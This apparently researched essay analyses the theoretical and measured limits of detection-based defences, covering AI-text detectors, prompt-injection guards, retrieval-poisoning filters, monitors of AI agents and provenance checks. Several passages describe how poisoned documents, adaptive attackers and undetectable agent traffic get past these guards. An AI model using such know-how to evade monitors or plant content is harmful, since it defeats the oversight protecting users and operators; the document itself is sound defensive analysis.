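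The study used English text from 2024 and nine detectors that anyone can download. The commercial detectors in the other audits might have done better, so the study's results apply only to those nine. For the invisible characters, we know that the evidence was still in the text.

### How much do human and AI text overlap now?

Any detector's error sum is an upper limit on the overlap, so a detector with low error rates can show that the overlap is small. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 passages. If the passages were independent, we could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below about 0.6%. Adding the highest miss rate, 0.7%, gives an error sum of about 1.3%, so the total variation would be at least 0.98. The real margin of error is wider because the passages came from only 99 authors.

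This applies to passages like those in the test and to AI text from simple prompts. The models of the mid-2020s are far more capable than GPT-2, but they have not made detection on such text as hard as Sadasivan and colleagues feared. Their theorem still holds, but TV has not fallen far enough for the limit to matter much here.

We can also use Garland's result in reverse, to infer from a detector's error rates how many people write like AI. If someone's writing is within a TV of 0.05 of AI text, a detector with a miss rate of 0.7% must flag at least 94.3% of their honest work. If the detector's average FPR is below 0.6%, such people make up at most about 0.6% of the writers, compared with 10% in Garland's example.

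Epoch AI's writers were not students, whose writing may be harder to tell apart from AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram also had very low FPRs on real application essays from before ChatGPT. But nobody knows which later applicants used AI, so the study could not measure misses. An FPR alone doesn't measure overlap, since a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero. The low rates also held only for clear "AI" verdicts, and counting "mixed" verdicts as accusations too made the FPR much higher.

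A low average false positive rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 1% of students face a rate of 40%, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the average. An audit that includes few of these students would probably not detect the problem, which is a good reason to follow Garland's advice and test each group separately.

When a model imitates a particular author, Q changes, so we can't infer the new overlap from the small overlap for simple prompts. The detectors' higher miss rates might mean that the imitation is nearly perfect, or only that the detectors had learned to recognise a chatbot's usual style. Showing that no detector could succeed would require an upper limit on TV, which none of these audits provides.

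Many texts also mix human and AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model lightly edited the abstracts from those years, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. These flags are false alarms if a journal allows authors to edit with AI. If the journal forbids it, the edited abstracts that the detectors didn't flag are misses. We have to decide whether AI-edited texts belong to P or Q before we can ask how much the two overlap.

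## Does the limit show that detection alone is not enough?

People sometimes use the total variation limit to argue that nobody should protect a system by detection alone. The argument has four steps.

1. A guard sees only certain evidence about each case.
2. Harmless and harmful cases overlap in that evidence.
3. Therefore every guard makes some errors.
4. Therefore detection alone is inadequate.

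Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, since the two error rates add up to at least the overlap. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because the premises hold even when the overlap is one in a billion. Spam filters make both kinds of error, but many people use nothing else against spam, because a missed spam message wastes only a few seconds. To show that detection is inadequate for some purpose, we need to know how large the overlap is, how much harm each error does and how many attempts the guard will face.

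The errors in step 3 could also all be false alarms, so anyone who worries about misses must show that the defender cannot tolerate those false alarms.

A defender can also change the evidence in step 1. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents that jointly explore a server, lists the options that remain when the agents' traffic looks exactly like ordinary traffic. The defender can disclose less, accept some leakage, or keep relying on detection but ask for more evidence, such as stronger proof that a visitor is authorised.

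*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger hypothesis, that any attempt to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through must make a system less useful, for example by blocking more harmless content. Kuamr works for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI. The hypothesis is true of a guard that already does as well as the evidence allows, but a weaker guard, such as the rule that flags 2s and 4s in the four-score example, can be improved to reduce both false alarms and misses.

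### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker makes k independent attempts. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − FNR)ᵏ.

If a guard has a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.20 and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10 attempts gets through is 0.89. With an FNR of 0.0001, the chance is only 0.095 for 1,000 attempts. The first guard should not be the only protection against something that needs to succeed just once to cause a disaster. The second might be good enough for a less serious harm.

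Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same message ten times to a guard that does not randomise, the verdict is the same each time, so the probability that at least one attempt gets past the first guard stays at 0.20. If the attacker tries ten different methods and the guard tends to miss different ones on different occasions, that probability could reach 1. For the second guard, it cannot exceed 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.10, however the attempts are related. But this bound assumes that the miss rate stays the same, and an attacker who learns from each failure can move to cases that the guard is more likely to miss.

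The defender can limit the number of attempts. If the first flag closes an attacker's account, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which has a probability of 0.20 for the weaker guard. However, the attacker may open another account. False alarms also add up over many requests. With an FPR of 0.1% and independent errors, a harmless user who makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of losing their account.

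*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) accounts for the loss caused by a miss. Suppose that a share α of requests comes from attackers, that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and that each such output causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least ασλ.

For example, if one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the guard misses 20% of attacks and each miss costs £10,000, the expected loss is £200,000 per million requests. If the guard misses one attack in 10,000, the expected loss falls to £100. Amer and colleagues stress that σ has to describe the attackers. A guard may have a very low error rate on ordinary requests and still miss most of those attackers choose.

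### Filters that vet documents on arrival

*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) applies the limit to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up passages in a collection of documents before it answers a question. If outsiders can add to the collection, for example by editing a public wiki, they can plant false claims. In one test, the model repeated a false claim for 88% of the targeted questions when the collection included planted documents, and for none of them when it didn't.

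One defence is to vet documents when they arrive. The proof covers every filter that sees only a fixed set of reference questions and numerical summaries of the newly submitted documents. The bound is the same as before, TPR ≤ FPR + TV, but TV now compares batches of planted documents with batches of legitimate ones. The smaller the TV, the more the bound restricts the filter.

Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on many features that a filter of this kind could compute. It separated planted batches from the collection's ordinary content perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When they compared planted batches with legitimate uploads they had built to occupy the same sparsely covered parts of the collection, the AUROC fell to 0.46, about the same as guessing.

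The classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the matched uploads when its threshold was set to give a 1% false positive rate on a stream of legitimate uploads that included the matched ones.

Pathak and Sharma treat this as a measurement of a total variation (TV) close to zero, but a better classifier might still separate the two batches. They also give a geometric argument that the batches should look alike, which makes a small TV plausible but does not prove it.

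The overlap also depends on how common the matched uploads are. Suppose they make up a share s of legitimate uploads, planted batches look exactly like them, and no other legitimate uploads do. Each such batch is then s times as likely among legitimate uploads as among planted ones, so the overlap is s.

If s were 1%, a filter could catch every attack at an FPR of 1% by blocking everything of this kind. That would be bad for people who contribute niche material, since the filter would reject all of it. In the test, s seems to have been about a quarter. The classifier flagged 3.8% of the matched legitimate uploads. If it flagged almost no others, the matched ones must have made up about 26% of the stream to give an overall FPR of 1%.

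The researchers also built a detector outside the class their proof covers. It tracks which questions retrieve new documents. Legitimate documents on a new topic usually help answer many people's questions, while the planted ones were retrieved almost only for their target. In a test with 300 targets, this detector caught every attack at a false positive rate of 1%.

This is also a detector, so the study shows that one body of evidence may be inadequate, not that detection in general is. Pathak and Sharma make the same distinction. They also expect that attackers who knew about the second detector could weaken its signal, and they leave that problem to future work.

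### How often do guards for language models fail?

Many companies put a guard in front of a language model to catch prompt injection, which is text that tries to make the model ignore its instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven such guards. It measured misses on a general set of attacks, and false alarms on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about computer security or how to write instructions for a model. The table shows five of the guards.

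| Guard | Attacks missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | about 1% | 38% |
| ProtectAI | 14% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 6% | 80% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 63% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 58% | 18% |

Shire and Kim trained the first guard themselves, and the miss rate in the table follows from the other scores they report for it. They used the other four as their developers released them. The last two are general safety classifiers, so their high miss rates on this task are not surprising.

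The look-alikes are a deliberately hard test. The first guard flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. A company whose users rarely discuss security would see far fewer false alarms than the table shows, while one that serves security engineers might see nearly as many.

The errors in the table come from the guards, not from overlap between attacks and harmless prompts. Shire and Kim's labels depend on what a prompt says, so the same prompt cannot be both an attack and harmless. Apart from labelling mistakes, the two sets therefore do not overlap, and someone who read every prompt correctly would make no errors.

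Human labelling also supports this. Two people independently labelled 200 of the look-alikes as harmless or not, and they agreed on 199. People could clearly recognise the harmless prompts, but the sample contained too few attacks to give a good estimate of how many attacks they would miss.

The researchers also retrained their guards with extra harmless look-alikes. This almost eliminated false alarms on the 600 test prompts they had written themselves, with no measurable loss on the general test. But the false alarm rate stayed well above 10% on the 872 prompts from public collections, and nobody has tested whether training on more prompts like those would help.

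Shire and Kim found no threshold at which any guard they trained flagged at most 10% of the public look-alikes and kept a high score on the general test. The best guard's lowest false alarm rate averaged 23%. That guard gave many harmless prompts a score near 1, so raising the threshold enough to clear them would also have let many attacks through.

In *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, Gupta (2025) reports that three other guard tools flagged 11%, 13% and 63% of harmless prompts, while 28%, 23% and 16% of 100 attacks succeeded against them. The tools' miss rates must be at least that high, because some attacks fail even when a guard lets them through. Even with no guard, only 54% succeeded. Gupta was comparing these tools with Gupta's own defence, and the harmless prompts covered only ten kinds of task.

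Developers also publish error rates for their own guards. Shire and Kim note that the figures for ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI come from private test sets, so nobody else can check them.

Even an independent test can give a guardrail evidence that it would not have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that the same guardrail, facing the same attacks, had a significant benefit in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text it could read during scoring.

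Shire and Kim's attacks were fixed in advance, and a guard that does well on fixed attacks may fail when the attacker adapts. *ConfGuard* (2026) studied AI agents that use sensor readings to plan machine maintenance. When an attacker altered the readings in one fixed way, a statistical detector caught every altered sample and flagged only 1.9% of the normal ones. But it failed against an attacker who adjusted the alterations to stay below its threshold. The study's preferred defence checks a quantity that the machine's physics constrains, so a defender can calculate in advance how much such an attacker could alter the readings. The defence's developers do not claim that it catches more attacks than a well-tuned detector.

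A guard can also fail because it lacks information about what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors that approve or block a single exchange between an AI agent and another system. In one control, the researchers chose which value was correct and did not give the monitor that information. Anyone who knew their choice could have classified every case correctly, so TV was 1. The monitor did no better than a coin toss, 50 percentage points below the best possible accuracy. It failed because it lacked information about the sources, not because the evidence overlapped or its reasoning was poor.

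Overlap is real when the harm depends on something the text doesn't reveal. A careful parent and someone who wants to hurt a relative could use exactly the same words to ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and no detector, however good, could tell them apart from the question alone. A benchmark that gives each text a single label leaves out this problem, so its error rates could be far higher or far lower than the overlap a guard would face in use.

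### Do other impossibility proofs settle the matter?

Several other proofs conclude that guards for AI systems must sometimes fail. They rest on different premises from the total variation limit, and most give no failure rate.

Amer and colleagues start from undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would ever delete a file. We can take any program that deletes nothing and add an instruction to delete a file at the end. The new program breaks the policy only if the original finishes. We could therefore use a guard that judged every program correctly to determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

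If a language model can produce every possible text, a perfect guard exists only when the policy is decidable. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts. A guard that blocks every text such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. For any probability distribution over a model's outputs, some finite list of texts accounts for more than 99.9999% of the total. A guard could pass the permitted texts on that list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and it would wrongly block fewer than one output in a million. No algorithm can construct such a guard for every possible list, but the guard exists for each one, so undecidability sets no minimum for the average error.

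This result can apply where the total variation limit does not, and vice versa. A program's text determines what it will do on a given input, so no text is both forbidden and permitted. TV is therefore 1 and the total variation limit allows zero error, but no algorithm judges every program correctly. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, an exact guard exists in principle, because a finite list could record the right verdict for each text. That list would still make errors on the question about cleaning products, because the right verdict depends on who is asking.

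The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) also describes a consequence of Amer and colleagues' theorems. They show that no algorithm can list all the programs that never perform a harmful action without also listing some that do. Any procedure that certifies only safe programs must therefore leave some safe ones out. The omitted programs might be ones that nobody would want to run.

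In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can make an AI system secure against every attack. The argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, his proof that any consistent set of mathematical rules that an algorithm can check, if it covers enough arithmetic, leaves some true statements unproved. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

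A rule that blocked everything would stop every attack, so a result of this kind matters only if the system must also remain useful. Even if a successful attack exists, it may be hard to find. In its announcement of the paper, NIST (2026) concludes that defenders should keep searching for weaknesses, with the aim of making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. In our terms, this would reduce the number of attempts without requiring an FNR of zero.

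Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a defence that rewrites prompts before a model sees them. They prove that it cannot have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

For example, suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how dangerous each prompt is, and prompts below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves all safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. If it is continuous, it must also leave a prompt at 0.5 unchanged, although that prompt is not below the threshold.

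The failure in this example is tiny. If a defence replaced every dangerous prompt x with 1 − x, 0.5 would be the only prompt it failed to make safe. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a larger unsafe region remains if the danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. They checked their proofs by computer, which confirms the logic but not that real prompts and defences meet the conditions.

The trilemma theorem excludes discrete classifiers, filters on a model's outputs and systems that can reject a prompt. It therefore doesn't cover a guard that either flags or passes each case, so it cannot show that detection is inadequate.

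### Defences that do not depend on recognising attacks

Amer and colleagues also prove that restricted permissions can be enforced exactly. No guard can tell from the text of every program whether it would delete a file, but a monitor can watch a program run and stop it whenever it is about to delete one. This works only if we can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop each one. If the harm lies in the content of a file that a program writes, the monitor has to judge that content, which is the original problem again.

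Blocking a whole class of actions is still subject to the total variation limit, because it amounts to a test that flags everything in that class, with an FNR of 0 and an FPR of 1. It prevents all the harmless uses, but its FNR stays at 0 whatever an opponent does, as long as the harm requires an action of that class.

Suppose an AI assistant receives 200 requests a month to send a company file to an outside address, and two of them come from attackers. If the company removes the assistant's ability to send files, it loses 198 legitimate uses. If it instead relies on a guard that blocks 5% of legitimate requests and misses 20% of attacks, it loses about 10 legitimate uses, and attackers steal an average of 0.4 files. Removing the ability is better if one stolen file is worse than about 470 lost uses. If attackers learn to get past the guard every time, that threshold falls to about 94 lost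 uses.

A provenance check is more selective because it is based on where information came from. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) puts a trusted layer between AI agents and their tools. Without determining whether outside content contains an attack, the layer labels some of it as untrusted and blocks critical actions, such as exporting passwords, if that untrusted content has influenced the agent.

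In their test of 24 attacks, all succeeded against an undefended system, 62.5% succeeded against each of two text scanners, and none succeeded against the provenance check. With so few attacks, the true success rate against the check could be as high as 12%. The researchers also sketch a proof that the check works if every tool call passes through the trusted layer. Where that condition holds, the proof sketch is stronger evidence than the test.

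Like a watermark, the label is evidence that the defender creates. The check is a test that uses this evidence, and it produces false alarms. The agents could complete only 67% of the legitimate tasks, because people sometimes want an agent to act on outside information, such as by paying an emailed invoice. Yocam and colleagues raised this to 100% by adding an audited way to approve such content, and none of the attacks they tried got through. In practice, someone has to decide what to approve, and an attacker may be able to fool them.

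Gupta's defence tries to control which parts of a text can influence others inside the language model, based on where each part came from. None of 346 attacks succeeded, but responses took about twice as long. Gupta claims to prove that less trusted text cannot influence more trusted text. The proof doesn't establish this, because the rule in the paper blocks influence in the opposite direction, by stopping less trusted text from drawing on more trusted text. Gupta also says the method does not address attacks from text that is as trusted as its target.

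A third approach is to limit the damage from a miss. A bank can cap the size of transfers, and a company can keep backups so it can restore deleted files. If a cap reduces the loss from a successful fraud from £50,000 to £500, it reduces the expected loss as much as a hundredfold cut in the FNR would.

Making misses less harmful also changes where the guard's threshold should be. In the four-score example with a base rate of 1%, if a damage limit makes a miss as bad as 20 false alarms instead of 60, the guard should stop flagging 3s, which lowers its FPR from 20% to 5%. Damage limits do not suit every harm. Nobody can make a published password secret again, although the company can change it.

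### What detection adds

These defences rarely make detection useless. Suppose the company with the AI assistant decides that a stolen confidential file is as bad as 1,000 lost uses, while any other stolen file is as bad as 50. It could stop the assistant from sending confidential files, which would block 20 legitimate requests a month. The table compares this restriction with the other options, using the same guard as before.

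| Policy | Legitimate requests blocked | Files stolen | Total cost, in lost uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard only | 10 | 0.4 | 410 |
| Ban on sending files | 198 | 0 | 198 |
| Confidentiality limit only | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| Limit and guard | 29 | 0.4 | 49 |

We assume that an attacker who cannot get a confidential file takes another one. Detection alone is the worst of the four options, but adding detection to the limit cuts the loss by more than half. If attackers learn to evade the guard completely, the loss is 129 with both, slightly more than with the limit alone, and about 2,010 with the guard alone.

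With other numbers, detection alone could be best. If the worst theft were only as bad as 50 lost uses, relying on the guard would do about as much harm as 30 lost uses a month, less than any of the alternatives. The argument against relying on detection is therefore strongest when a single miss does great harm, attackers can adapt, and the defender can restrict the dangerous actions without losing much.

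Detection can also help a defender respond. A flag may reveal that someone is attacking, and the defender can then close an account, look for earlier misses or fix a weakness before the next attempt. A permanent ban on an action prevents harm, but it may not reveal who tried to cause it unless the defender records the blocked attempts.

Despite their proof, Pathak and Sharma recommend keeping a filter on incoming documents alongside their later detector. One of their filters caught every attack of the crudest kind at a false positive rate of 1%. Their two batch checks added only about 10% to the time needed to store a document.
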